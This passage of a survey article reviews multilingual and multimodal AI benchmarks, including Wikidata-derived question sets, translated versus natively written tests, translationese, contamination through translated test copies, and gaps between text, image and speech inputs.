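WIT's separate scores for English and for the other languages are hard to interpret. The best model scored 0.344 on both, but it was trained on captions combined with Commons descriptions, many of which are in English even where the article is not. A model trained only on captions scored 0.169 in English and 0.114 in the other languages. Egyptian Arabic is an extreme case, with 245,931 training entries that have a Commons description and only 9,387 that have a caption.

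### Newer datasets built on entities

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers used language models for much of the question writing and began to test facts about an entity instead of only matching its pictures and texts. To build *WikiVQABench*, Shbita, Li and Gentile (2026) start with a WIT image and its caption, follow the link from the article to Wikidata, and collect the triples about the entity. They drop rare relations, identifiers and protected attributes such as religion, then turn the remaining triples into sentences. A small language model writes a multiple-choice question from the caption and these sentences. For example, the question for a photograph of the Temple of the Obelisks was which city hosts the temple, with Byblos as the right answer and Tripoli, Beirut and Sidon as the wrong ones.

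People accepted only 344 of the 2,369 questions (14.5%), even after allowing for revisions. They rejected the rest for factual errors, for not matching the picture, or for not requiring outside knowledge. The low rate is understandable, since the model that wrote the questions worked only from text. At that rate, a 1,000-question benchmark would need about 6,900 candidates, so most of the work is in the human review. The filter against identifiers also seems to have missed some, because 18.6% of the final questions ask for an identifier or a category, including codes from a medical index. Fifteen models scored from 24.7%, which is no better than guessing, to 75.6%. With 344 questions, the margin of error on a score near 70% is about 5 points either way, so the benchmark can separate weak models from strong ones but not models with similar scores.

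Other researchers leave more of the checking to models. *CrossModalQA* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts triples from Wikipedia articles, links the entities to Wikidata and retrieves their images. Because the links are often wrong, a vision-language model discards images that do not show the entity. The researchers then generate each question from a connected piece of the graph, so answering it may require several facts in a row. They keep a question only if it requires evidence from more than one modality.

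Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, applied the method to training data on a far larger scale. They selected entities linked to one of 42 countries by one of 76 relations, such as place of birth. For each relation, they prepared a question template in each of 39 languages, such as "Where was this person born?", and filled in the answer from Wikidata. Language models made the wording more natural without naming the entity in the question, and vision-language models removed mismatched images. The resulting dataset has 22 million items according to the paper's text, but 14 million after filtering according to one of its diagrams.

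In 2025, Nyandwi and colleagues trained a model further on this data, which raised its average score over seven benchmarks from 55.3 to 60.3. The largest gain, from 66.0 to 81.1 on a test of recognising entities, accounted for about 43% of the total improvement. Scores on the other six rose by an average of 3.3 points. Training on entities therefore seems to help most with naming entities, which fits the weak transfer from WIT to everyday photographs.

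Entities also have locations, so a benchmark can test whether a model answers questions about a place better in the local language. *Traveling Across Languages* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 landmarks for each of 15 languages, all in countries with one official language. A model wrote two questions about each landmark from its photograph and English Wikipedia page, then translated them into the other 14 languages. GPT-4o scored 68.3 in English, 69.2 in the landmark's local language and an average of 64.4 in the remaining 13. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better in English than in the local language, scoring 56.6 and 55.2, and averaged 51.0 in the rest. Because the questions come from English pages, they cover what English-speaking editors thought worth recording, and the benchmark may understate the advantage of the local language.

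Many newer datasets are monolingual, even though the knowledge graph they draw on has labels in many languages. *M³-VQA* (2026) links every entity to Wikidata and then drops those without an English Wikipedia page. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), another set of questions about pictures that relies on Wikidata, is also restricted to English.

### What encyclopedic sources leave out

An encyclopedia covers things that someone considered notable. It has few pictures of an ordinary kitchen or a bus queue, so items built from it test little of how a system handles everyday scenes. Its coverage of notable things is also uneven. In a sample of about 400,000 Wikidata entities with WIT images, Shbita and colleagues counted the type "human" 267,990 times and "city" 8,850 times. In the 18,000-sample dataset that *DeepMEL* (2025) describes for linking mentions to Wikidata entities, most entities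 are people. MLM avoids this imbalance by including only settlements, so its scores apply only to settlements.

Sources are also uneven across languages. *Towards Cross-Lingual Explanation of Artwork in Large-scale Vision Language Models* (2024), which draws on Wikipedia in ten languages, cautions that non-English pages are often less well maintained and that Chinese pages mix traditional and simplified characters. Images containing text are uneven too. *ImgMT* (2026) collects versions of the same Commons image with the words in different languages, such as a diagram with translated labels. English appears in about 5,000 of its 35,612 image pairs and Northern Sami in only four. A dataset like this can include a language but have too few examples to test it realistically.

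Using existing models to select facts narrows the material further. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models still know a fact when the question changes form. It uses only facts that four families of models already knew, which left 21,355 of 205,194 facts about species and landmarks. This filter suits the test, because a model can't lose a fact it never had. But the remaining facts are the best known, so results on them probably overstate how stable a model's knowledge is in general.

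Contamination is the hardest of these problems to fix. Wikipedia is a standard part of language models' training data, and WIT and the dataset of Nyandwi and colleagues turn the same pages and pictures into training examples. Srinivasan and colleagues made sure that no image appears in both the training and test parts of WIT, but each part can still contain a different photograph of the same mountain. Keeping the test answers private would help little, since anyone can look up the facts.

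One response is to use entities about which Wikidata has few facts. *TailNLG* (2026) does this for a task in which models turn triples into sentences in several languages. The approach only partly works, because the same relations recur across items and a model may know them from better-known entities. The number of facts is also a crude measure of what models have not seen, since Wikidata can have many facts about a place that is little known to people who write in English.

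## Carrying a test into other languages

Wikidata has labels in many languages, so a test item built from it is fairly easy to restate in another language. But most test items are sentences written in one language, usually English. To test a system in Hindi, a researcher can translate those sentences, which gives parallel items, or collect questions that Hindi speakers wrote, which gives in-language items.

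Manea and Libovický trace the dispute between the two methods to two competing aims. The first is language neutrality, which means that a system treats the same thing the same way in every language. It should identify a photograph of the Eiffel Tower as the Eiffel Tower in Czech too, for example. The second is cultural awareness, which sometimes requires a different answer to the same input, since "a family meal" might mean turkey and pie to an American and miso soup to someone in Japan. Parallel items suit language neutrality, while in-language items suit cultural awareness but make languages harder to compare. Manea and Libovický say that scores on culture-aware benchmarks are never directly comparable across languages.

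### Translating the test

Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PAMUK-BENCH*, describe a large parallel benchmark for images and text, released in November 2026. They started from 10,200 English prompts. Of these, 10,000 are captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 200 come from DrawBench, a set of test prompts for image generators. The target languages are Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. The translation had four steps:

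1. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a Romanian version of every prompt, and three Romanian speakers corrected the drafts.
2. Three systems (DeepL, Google Translate and Claude) translated each prompt into the other five languages, once from the English and once from the corrected Romanian. This gave six drafts per prompt and language.
3. Where at least three of the six drafts were identical, the team accepted that draft without review.
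4. People corrected or rewrote the rest, with the English prompt, a draft and usually a photograph on the screen.

The voting rule accepted 11,695 of the 61,200 translations, and people handled the other 49,505, including all the Romanian ones. The rule accepted 29% of prompts in French and Italian, 27% in Danish, 19% in Arabic and 9% in Hindi, so it would probably save little work in a language with less data than Hindi. The manual work took about 640 hours, or 47 seconds per prompt, which is enough time to fix a ten-word caption but hardly enough to rethink it.

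The threshold of three matching drafts came from a trial on 200 prompts that one annotator translated into French. It was the lowest number at which every accepted draft agreed with the annotator's version. The team then used it for all five languages without repeating the trial. The six drafts are not fully independent, because each system contributes two and the Romanian source itself began as a Claude draft, so three identical drafts can share a mistake. The English word "doctor" can refer to a man or a woman, but Arabic, Hindi, Romanian and French often force a choice. Gheorghe and colleagues acknowledge that the machine translations' gender biases carry over into their data.

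The checks suggest that the accepted machine translations kept the prompts' meaning. Reviewers translated 100 of the automatically accepted prompts in each language, and their versions scored between 0.947 and 0.974 against the machine translations on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality on which unrelated prompts score about 0.47. The three Romanian reviewers' translations of 100 shared prompts averaged 0.932 against each other and were identical in 42% of cases. So the accepted machine translations are about as close to a human version as two human versions are to each other.

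Gheorghe and colleagues told reviewers to put fidelity to the English prompt ahead of correct language and matching the picture. Reviewers could not add details that appear in the photograph but not in the English, and where DrawBench misspells a word on purpose, they had to misspell the translation in a similar way. Fidelity matters because the benchmark inherits 530,360 human judgements of which images suit which English prompt, and these remain valid only if the translation means the same. The Hindi prompts therefore test whether a system can handle English captions translated into Hindi, which may differ from what a Hindi speaker would type.

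The benchmark has five tasks: generating an image from a prompt, captioning an image, finding images that match a prompt, predicting how well an image generator will handle a prompt, and predicting how well an image search will. All seven languages use the same split of 6,080 training, 2,040 validation and 2,080 test prompts, so no test prompt has a translation in the training data. In the table of selected results, "as released" means without further training, and the last column is the share of the language gap that fine-tuning removed.

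| Task and model | Measure | English, as released | Other six languages, as released | Other six, fine-tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, PixArt-Sigma | Predicted human preference | 29.67 | 21.13 | 28.07 | 81% |
| Generation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Predicted human preference | 26.00 | 16.98 | 20.77 | 42% |
| Captioning, BLIP-2 | COMET | 0.681 | 0.428 | 0.657 | 91% |
| Captioning, LLaVA-1.5 | COMET | 0.629 | 0.464 | 0.655 | 116% |
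| Search, CLIP with a multilingual text encoder | Mean of 1/rank of first match | 0.552 | 0.400 | 0.535 | 89% |
| Search, BLIP-2 | Mean of 1/rank of first match | 0.619 | 0.064 | 0.304 | 43% |
| Predicting generation difficulty, BERT | Correlation with human ratings | 0.601 | 0.502 | 0.573 | 72% |
| Predicting search difficulty, Long-CLIP | Correlation with search precision | 0.599 | 0.526 | 0.601 | 103% |

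Gheorghe and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning closes most of the gap, though not in every case, and the table supports this. But the English scores come from models without fine-tuning, so the comparison is uneven for captioning and search. Training on the benchmark teaches a model to write Hindi captions, but it also teaches the short style of MS COCO captions, which would presumably raise the English score too. LLaVA-1.5 tended to write long descriptions before the training, and an improvement equal to 116% of the gap must come partly from something besides language.

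The image generators are a fairer test because the English score is close to the highest they could reach. Gheorghe and colleagues trained them to reproduce, from a translated prompt, the picture that the original model makes from the English one. On predicted human preference, the four generators recovered 42%, 53%, 81% and 92% of the loss. For two of them, the team also had to convert Arabic and Hindi prompts into Latin letters.

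Many parallel benchmarks get less human attention. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate five established English image benchmarks into French, German, Italian and Spanish, creating MEVBench. They put the total at about 150,000 examples, though their counts for the five benchmarks add up to 115,160. Human reviewers checked the accompanying training data, but the paper describes no such check of the tests. The reviewers accepted 95.6% to 99.6% of the translated training questions, depending on the language, but a different model had translated those.

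A few bad translations in a hundred matter when the gap in scores between languages is small. On MMBench, one of the five benchmarks, a model built on Qwen3-4B and trained in all five languages scored 79.8 in English and averaged 79.0 in the other four. Translation errors alone could account for this 0.8-point gap.

### Collecting questions that already exist

Schools and licensing authorities around the world write exam questions in their own languages, with reference answers. Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues (2025) gathered 20,911 multiple-choice questions from such exams for *Kaleidoscope*, a benchmark they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The questions cover 18 languages and 14 subjects, and about 55% need an image, such as a diagram, map or table. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

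Contributors from 20 countries, most of them independent researchers, answered an open call and collected exams from government websites, question banks and other public collections. Two people independently checked each exam against the guidelines and its licence, and the team kept only exams that both approved. Software and language models then extracted the questions and pictures, and people checked that each picture was paired with the right question and that formulas were intact. A script looked for duplicates and formatting errors before two more people reviewed the files.

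As a last check, the team looked at questions that every model failed. If one had a missing picture or a wrong answer key, they reviewed the whole exam. This is sensible, but it catches only faults that make a question look hard, so it would miss a question that gives away its answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped restructure the extracted text and were later tested, although nothing in the results shows that this favoured them.

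The scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, well behind current ones, and each language counts equally in the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.1%, GPT-4o 58.3% and the largest open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 52.9%. Models with eight billion parameters or fewer scored between 31% and 40%. Claude scored 55.6% on questions with images and 73.5% on text-only questions. GPT-4o gave no valid answer to 10.5% of the image questions, so its low score is partly due to refusals or answers that weren't in the required form.

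Salazar and colleagues also removed the pictures to see how much they mattered. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.9% on image questions with the picture and 33.4% without it, so it kept about 70% of its margin over guessing.

All the models did better on average in languages with Latin script than in others, and they generally did worst in the less-resourced languages. But the benchmark's composition makes it hard to say how much of this is due to language:

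| Language | Resource level | Subjects | Questions with images | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | High | 12 | 1,000 | 886 |
| English | High | 9 | 814 | 814 |
| Russian | High | 1 | 872 | 872 |
| Lithuanian | Middle | 6 | 340 | 340 |
| Telugu | Low | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Nepali | Low | 1 | 126 | 0 |

Salazar and colleagues class only Telugu and Nepali as low-resource, and every question in those two languages has an image. Suppose a model got Claude's average scores, 55.6% on questions with images and 73.5% on questions without, in every language. It would score 64.6% in English, where half the questions have images, and 55.6% in Telugu. This nine-point gap would come entirely from the share of questions with images.

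Comparing only image questions removes that problem, but the languages still cover different subjects. Eight of the 18 (Croatian, French, German, Hungarian, Nepali, Russian, Serbian and Telugu) cover only one, and scores vary widely by subject. On image questions, Claude scored 93.4% in sociology and 44.4% in mathematics. Lithuanian, a middle-resource language, had the highest scores of any language. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because its questions come from college graduation exams and lean towards the humanities and social sciences. They also give the lack of text-only questions as one reason for the low Telugu and Nepali scores.

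The benchmark is still sound for ranking models within one language, where every model faces the same questions, provided the models also get the same instructions. But in this study, the large commercial models received instructions in the language of the question and reasoned step by step, while the open-weight models received English instructions and answered directly. Each question is labeled with its subject, educational level and image type, so a researcher can compare Hindi and English image questions in physics, for example. That is fairer than comparing total scores, but the two physics exams may still differ in difficulty.

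### Asking native speakers to write about pictures

Writers in different languages can all start from photographs instead of translating sentences. MaRVL uses different photographs for each language, while Crossmodal-3600 uses the same ones for all.

Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) built MaRVL, described in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, so that native speakers would choose the content as well as the words. The team took 18 broad topics, such as musical instruments, from a dictionary project that covers languages worldwide. For each topic, five native speakers each of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese named common, concrete things in their own culture. The team kept the most popular ones, which gave 86 to 96 concepts per language. About a fifth are missing from English WordNet, the word database from which the image collection ImageNet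 took its categories. One is *yağlı güreş*, Turkish oil wrestling, which a translated English test would be unlikely to include.

Other native speakers found about 12 photographs of each concept. A writer then saw four random pairs of these photographs and wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. A model has to label the sentence true or false for each pair, so guessing scores 50%. The 1,411 sentences yielded 5,670 items. New validators who had not seen the answers agreed with them 96% of the time on average.

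Like Kaleidoscope, MaRVL changes language and content together, but Liu and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the two. They translated the Chinese part of MaRVL into English by hand. They also took 1,000 items from NLVR2, an English benchmark with the same task, and translated them into Chinese. This gives all four combinations of language and content. The scores are for two small multilingual models of the time, mUNITER and xUNITER, which had learned the task only in English:

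| Where the content comes from | Sentences in English | Sentences in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English benchmark | 72.2 and 73.0 | 56.2 and 57.1 |
| MaRVL, chosen by Chinese speakers | 61.3 and 64.4 | 56.8 and 55.0 |

Scores fell 16 points when only the language changed. They fell about 10 points on average when only the content changed, which Liu and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar concepts and images. When both changed, scores fell 15 points for mUNITER and 18 for xUNITER, far less than the sum. The two losses together would take both models below 50%, the score for guessing, so the test could not measure their full effect. The smaller drop is therefore not evidence that local content does little harm once the language has changed. A benchmark needs scores well above guessing before it can measure how two changes combine.

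The same design works with newer data such as CVQA, which Manea and Libovický consider one of the most comprehensive tests of cultural awareness. It has questions about local photographs from 39 country-language pairs, with each question in both the local language and English. The two versions have the same content, so a difference in scores between them reflects language and translation. Scores for different countries are still not comparable. Manea and Libovický found no benchmark with the opposite design, in which the texts are translations of each other and the pictures vary by region.

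*Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022), the captioning benchmark that appeared earlier as XM3600, has 100 photographs for each of its 36 languages. The team used the location data stored in the files to choose photographs taken, where possible, in an area where people speak the language. For Persian they had to take 14 photographs from elsewhere on the continent. For Hindi all 100 come from anywhere in the world, because the ones from the region had already been used for Bengali and Telugu.

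Without guidance, one writer may describe the objects in a photograph while another tells a story about them. To get a consistent style without translation, Thapliyal and colleagues first had annotators rate English captions that a model had generated for 15 photographs. The annotators then saw the photographs again without the English captions and wrote captions in their own language. The batch was large enough that they remembered the style but not the wording. For a photograph of a row of vintage cars in a Stuttgart museum, the Spanish captions mention a car with the number 42 and the Thai ones mention convertibles, but the English captions mention neither.

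The captions still differ in quality and number between languages. When annotators rated 600 captions per language, they judged 70% of the Swahili captions good or excellent, 77% of the Greek and 100% of the Bengali. Most photographs have at least two captions in each language except Bengali, which has one per photograph, and Maori, which mostly has one. A system's score depends on the reference captions, so part of any gap between its Swahili and Bengali scores may come from the references.

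*Wontopos Tablet 2* (August 2026), a study of memory search, used 300 of the photographs and their captions in 14 languages to test whether a system could find a photograph from its description. The study used this corpus instead of larger, translated ones because translated queries keep the English phrasing, and a test built on them would measure translation quality as well as search.

### Translationese

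Translationese is translated text that carries traces of its source language. Uppadhyay and colleagues define it as unnatural patterns that do not reflect how native speakers express themselves. A sentence may be grammatical but still follow the word order and word choice of the source. PaMuk-Bench's instruction to copy the style and phrasing of the English prompt makes some translationese almost unavoidable.

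Unnatural wording introduced by translation can distort a test through its questions or its reference answers. If the questions are in a kind of Hindi or Turkish that the system's users would not write, the score may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Thapliyal and colleagues point out that if the reference answers are unnatural, metrics based on overlapping words may favour systems that produce the same unnatural language. Earlier work by two of them found that CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human captions, agrees less well with human raters when the reference captions are translations.

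Their own results for 2022 captioning models differ sharply between the two kinds of reference. The best model, trained on English captions and machine translations of them, had CIDEr scores of 0.980 in English and 0.759 in Hindi when the references were MS COCO captions and their machine translations. On Crossmodal-3600, where native speakers wrote the captions, it scored 0.584 in English and 0.197 in Hindi. The English score fell by 40% and the Hindi score by 74%. The larger fall in Hindi fits the idea that a model trained on translationese does well on a test written in it. The evidence is weak, however, because the photographs also changed, and Manea and Libovický note that overlap metrics have a different scale in each language.

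### Contamination through translated copies

Translated test items often come from originals that have been public for years. If a model learned the English question and its answer during training, it may answer the Hindi version correctly without being able to work it out in Hindi. Training on a translated copy of a test can also raise a model's score on the English version.

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, produced this second effect deliberately. They translated three English multiple-choice tests into seven languages: MMLU, which covers school and professional knowledge, ARC Challenge, which covers science, and MathQA. They then trained two models on the translated test items, one test and one language at a time, and tested them on the English originals. These are the scores for LLaMA3-8B:

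| Test | No contamination | Trained on a translated copy (lowest to highest of seven languages) | Trained on the English test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 65.3 to 80.6 | 98.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 60.8 | 46.2 to 79.9 | 91.6 |
| MathQA | 42.0 | 81.7 to 95.1 | 97.8 |

European languages mostly had a larger effect than Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gains on MathQA were the most striking, possibly because numbers stay the same in translation. On ARC Challenge, some translated copies lowered the score, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translations.

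Standard detection methods almost completely missed the translated copies. One method, which compares the probability a model assigns to the test items in their original order and in a shuffled order, flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translations. Yao and colleagues proposed replacing the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This should raise the score of a model that can work out the answers, since most of the new options are absurd, but lower the score of one that memorised them, since it has learned every option as a correct answer.

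In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on English data plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items translated into Arabic. English MMLU scores rose with each increase in all four models, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral-7B and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. A contamination detector based on how confidently the model predicts each word did no better than chance. None of the four conditions used the same amount of Arabic translated from other questions, so part of the gain may come from extra practice with the format.

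The effect did not extend to XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage with each question. Two models improved on it, one showed no steady trend, and Mistral's score fell to 0.114 out of 1 when it had seen every test item in Arabic. This makes sense because a memorised answer helps less when the passage already contains it. Items that supply their own evidence are probably less vulnerable than questions of pure knowledge.

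Both experiments measured how contamination with translated copies affected scores on the English test. Uppadhyay and colleagues reverse this when they cite Yao's experiment in their October 2026 audit, describing contamination in English as raising scores on translations. That direction matters more for multilingual benchmarks, but there is less evidence for it. Abbas and colleagues cite 2025 work in which models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages.

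In their audit, Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven recent models for contamination on nine datasets. They had a large language model paraphrase each item nine times and checked whether the tested model did significantly better on the original wording. The share of model-language combinations with such an advantage was 67.9% for PAWS-X (a test of recognising paraphrases), 45.5% for the mathematics problems of MGSM and 21.0% for the African-language version of MGSM. For the other six datasets it was between 0% and 4.3%, no more than a 5% significance threshold would produce by chance. They conclude that the age and prominence of a dataset are strong predictors of contamination.

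The low rates are less reassuring for translated tests than for original ones. Two of the six clean-looking datasets, MMMLU and Global MMLU, are translations of MMLU, whose English questions have been public since 2020. The method detects an advantage on familiar wording, so it would miss a model that had learned the answer from the English question, because that model would do equally well on the translated item and on a paraphrase of it. MILU has no English original, so its 0% rate is better evidence that it is clean.

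Their second method asks a model to pick the original item from among near-copies. On MGSM, models recognised 44.0% of the English items and 29.6% of those in other languages, where guessing would give 20%. On PAWS-X the figures were 47.6% and 30.1%. These results are consistent with models having mostly seen the English originals, but Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that the test may work less well in other languages because the language model that writes the near-copies is weaker in them. The method is also sensitive to small changes. When they relabelled 100 identical English problems as coming from a different dataset, recognition changed by 1 point for one model and by 23 for another.

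Questions first written in the language being tested have no English original to leak, but the questions themselves can still end up in training data. Kaleidoscope's come from exams on public websites, where a model's developers may have collected them. Only three of the 23 model releases in the audit reported any test for contamination, and none of the three looked for translated copies.

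## Presenting the same content as text, image or speech

To measure the modality gap, a benchmark gives a system the same question as typed text, as an image and as a recording, much as a translated test changes the language and keeps the content. Most benchmarks don't allow this comparison. For instance, models did better on Kaleidoscope's text-only questions than on its image questions, but those are different questions, so modality may not explain the difference.

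### Two ways to change the form

The simpler way is to print or speak the same words. The image or recording then has the same content as the typed text, so a model that reads or hears perfectly should do equally well with it.

The other way is to replace the name of a thing with a picture of it. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), an English benchmark on everyday life in different regions, does this with 4,916 generated images. A placeholder such as "this food" replaces the name of the dish in the question, and the model has to say which region the dish comes from. A model can fail because it doesn't recognise the dish or because the picture is poor.

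The choice of pictures can noticeably change the result. *TokenSwap* (2026) compares two otherwise identical versions of a benchmark in which pictures stand in for concepts, one using generated pictures and the other using pictures retrieved from a web collection. Models scored 4.6% higher on average with the generated pictures, which narrowed the modality gap. They still scored best on text alone in both versions, and their ranking hardly changed. The direction of a modality gap is therefore more reliable than its size.

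### PM4Bench: printing the question on the picture

*PM4Bench* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) prints the same words as images in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. It has four tasks.

| Task | Items per language | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 1,730 | MMMU-Pro, college-level multiple-choice questions with pictures | Share correct |
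| Questions about several images | 109 | MMDU, dialogues about sets of images | Average of six ratings by GPT-4o |
| Safety | 500 | SafeBench, a set of harmful requests | Share of safe responses |
| Text recognition | 100 | Random Wikipedia entries, in 20 lines of shrinking type | Based on the type size at the first error |

For the first three tasks, GPT-4o drafted the translations and two native speakers separately revised each draft. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then chose the best of the three versions. It chose a human revision more than 99% of the time for the exam and safety tasks, but only 51% of the time for the questions about several images. Nearly half of the translations of those questions are therefore unedited machine output.

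Each exam question comes in two forms. In the first, the model gets the question as typed text and the pictures as separate files. In the second, it gets one image showing the question, answer options and pictures, and the typed prompt only tells it to answer the question in the image. The fonts vary between questions, but all ten language versions of a question share the same style.

Of the 11 models, all from 2024 or early 2025, ten scored lower on the exam task when everything was in one image. The table gives average scores across the ten languages for four of them, with the standard deviation between languages in points.

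| Model | Separate text and pictures | One image | Spread between languages, separate | Spread, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 28.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 40.5 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| QVQ-72B | 45.9 | 42.1 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 49.2 | 51.5 | 9.1 | 5.3 |

Gemini was the exception on this task, but it lost 11 points on the questions about several images, from 71.8 to 60.7.

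The image form also increased the differences in performance between languages. Gao and colleagues measured these differences with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It was higher in the image form for 82% of the models on the exam task, 100% on the questions about several images and 73% on the safety task. Most models therefore lose more from the image form in some languages than in others. Larger models did not solve the problem. Between the 8-billion and 78-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2.5, the coefficient on the exam task fell from 0.200 to 0.035 with separate text, but rose from 0.180 to 0.285 in the image form.

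On the safety task, scores generally rose in the image form, at least partly because models failed to read the harmful requests.

### Is the loss a failure to read?

Gao and colleagues suspected that models misread the printed text. To check, they asked each model to transcribe the images and compared its transcription scores with its task scores. The correlation exceeded 0.5 in absolute value for 91% of the models on the exam task and for 73% on each of the other two. They concluded that text recognition is a key factor.

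These correlations are weak evidence that poor reading causes wrong answers. Each appears to rest on only ten points, one per language, so a value of 0.5 could easily arise by chance (the usual 5% threshold is about 0.63). A third factor could also produce the correlation. Models are trained on less Thai than English in every form, so they would probably both read Thai less well and answer Thai questions less well, even if neither weakness caused the other. Proving causation would require an intervention, such as improving a model's reading and checking whether its answers improve, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge they did not do.

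*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models score lower on images of text because they misread them. Seven models answered seven English benchmarks as typed text, as images of printed text, and in two steps, first transcribing the image and then answering from the typed transcript. If misreading were the problem, the transcript would contain the same mistakes and the score would stay low. On grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6 on typed text, 30.7 on images and 94.8 in two steps, so it could read the problems well. Across all models and tasks, the correlation between transcription errors and accuracy was only 0.163.

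Most models gave answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when the question was an image instead of typed text, and they skipped the intermediate steps. Sun and colleagues then trained two open models to reproduce, from the image, the reasoning those models had written for the typed text. This raised their scores on images to the level of typed text or above. Because the training changed only the language part of the models, better image perception cannot explain the gain.

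However, their tests were all in English, the language that models read best. Misreading may well matter more in Thai or Arabic, but nobody seems to have run the two-step comparison on PM4Bench's ten languages.

Accuracy also depends on how the text in an image looks. In tests by Sun and colleagues, changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 38 points, and handwriting gave the lowest accuracy. Two models transcribed the handwriting with only 0.9% to 6.1% of words wrong, so handwriting can lower accuracy even when a model can read it. Images of real document pages often lowered scores much less than images of black text on a white canvas. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific articles, GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.9 with typed text to 77.3 with page images. The change of format may not explain the whole gain, because the images showed only the relevant pages and the model may have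 had less to search through.

The strongest models now do almost as well with an image of English text in a clear font as with the text itself. GPT-5.2 scored 95.8 on the typed mathematics problems and 96.5 on the printed ones. In *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026), Gemini did equally well with both forms, while Claude without extended thinking scored 100% with the image and 82.5% with typed text.

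Models are still less accurate when the text in an image is not in English. *MInfoVisQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on charts and tables in 24 languages, keeping the question in English and translating only the words inside the image. All 25 models lost accuracy. GPT-6 Astra fell from 86.7 with English labels to an average of 82.5 with the other 23 languages, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell by about 1.5 points.

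### Cross-modal consistency

Two forms can have equal average scores even though the model gets different questions right in each. Cross-modal consistency is the extent to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in every form. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and defined these measures:

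- **Render-equivalence rate.** The share of all questions for which the three answers are identical, whether right or wrong.
- **Cross-modality failure rate.** Among the questions that the model gets right in at least one form, the share that it does not get right in all three.

Each model also transcribed the image, and its consistency was measured only on the questions it transcribed perfectly. Consistency still ranged from 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek-VL2 model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3%. Even GPT-5-mini got at least one form wrong for 8.7% of the questions it could solve.

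The benefit of measuring consistency is clearest on newly generated systems of equations, which no model could have seen before. Mistral-Small scored 60.7% with text, 62.0% with the mixture and 62.0% with images, so its modality gap was about one point. Yet its three answers agreed on only 41.3% of the problems, whereas agreement would have been at least 60% if it had solved the same problems each time.

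Low consistency isn't always due to modality, because a model that changes its answer whenever a question looks slightly different would also score badly. Van Sprang and colleagues made ten images of each question in different fonts, resolutions and colours, and no model exceeded 72.1% on this harder version. A fair test of modality would compare how often answers change when a question's appearance varies within one modality with how often they change between modalities.

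### XModBench: six pairings of question and answer

The benchmarks described so far either give the answer options as text or have the model write the answer. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also varies the form of the options. Each item has a context, such as a barking dog, and four options to match to it. The context can be a sound, a picture or video, or a text, and the options take one of the other two forms, which gives six pairings. The 10,220 items are presented in all six, so there are 61,320 questions, covering perception, space, time, language and general knowledge.

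A control run without the context scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing among four options, so the options alone don't reveal the answers. The table shows the accuracy of people and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the 2025 tests.

| Context | Options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Text | 88.6 | 95.6 |
| Text | Vision | 79.8 | 91.8 |
| Sound | Text | 71.0 | 92.4 |
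| Text | Sound | 64.4 | 91.1 |
| Vision | Sound | 60.8 | 86.4 |
| Sound | Vision | 58.9 | 91.5 |
| Average | | 70.6 | 91.5 |

Modality disparity measures what happens when one form replaces another and the rest stays fixed. Writing A→V for the accuracy with a sound as context and pictures as options, the disparity between text and vision is

(A→V − A→T) + (V→A − T→A).

The first bracket replaces text with pictures in the options, and the second does so in the context. For Gemini this gives (58.9 − 71.0) + (60.8 − 64.4) = −15.7. Since this is a sum of two differences, the average loss per replacement is about 8 points. The same calculation for the other pairs, and for people, gives:

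| Replacement | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Text by vision | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Vision by sound | −33.0 | −3.9 |
| Text by sound | −48.7 | −9.5 |

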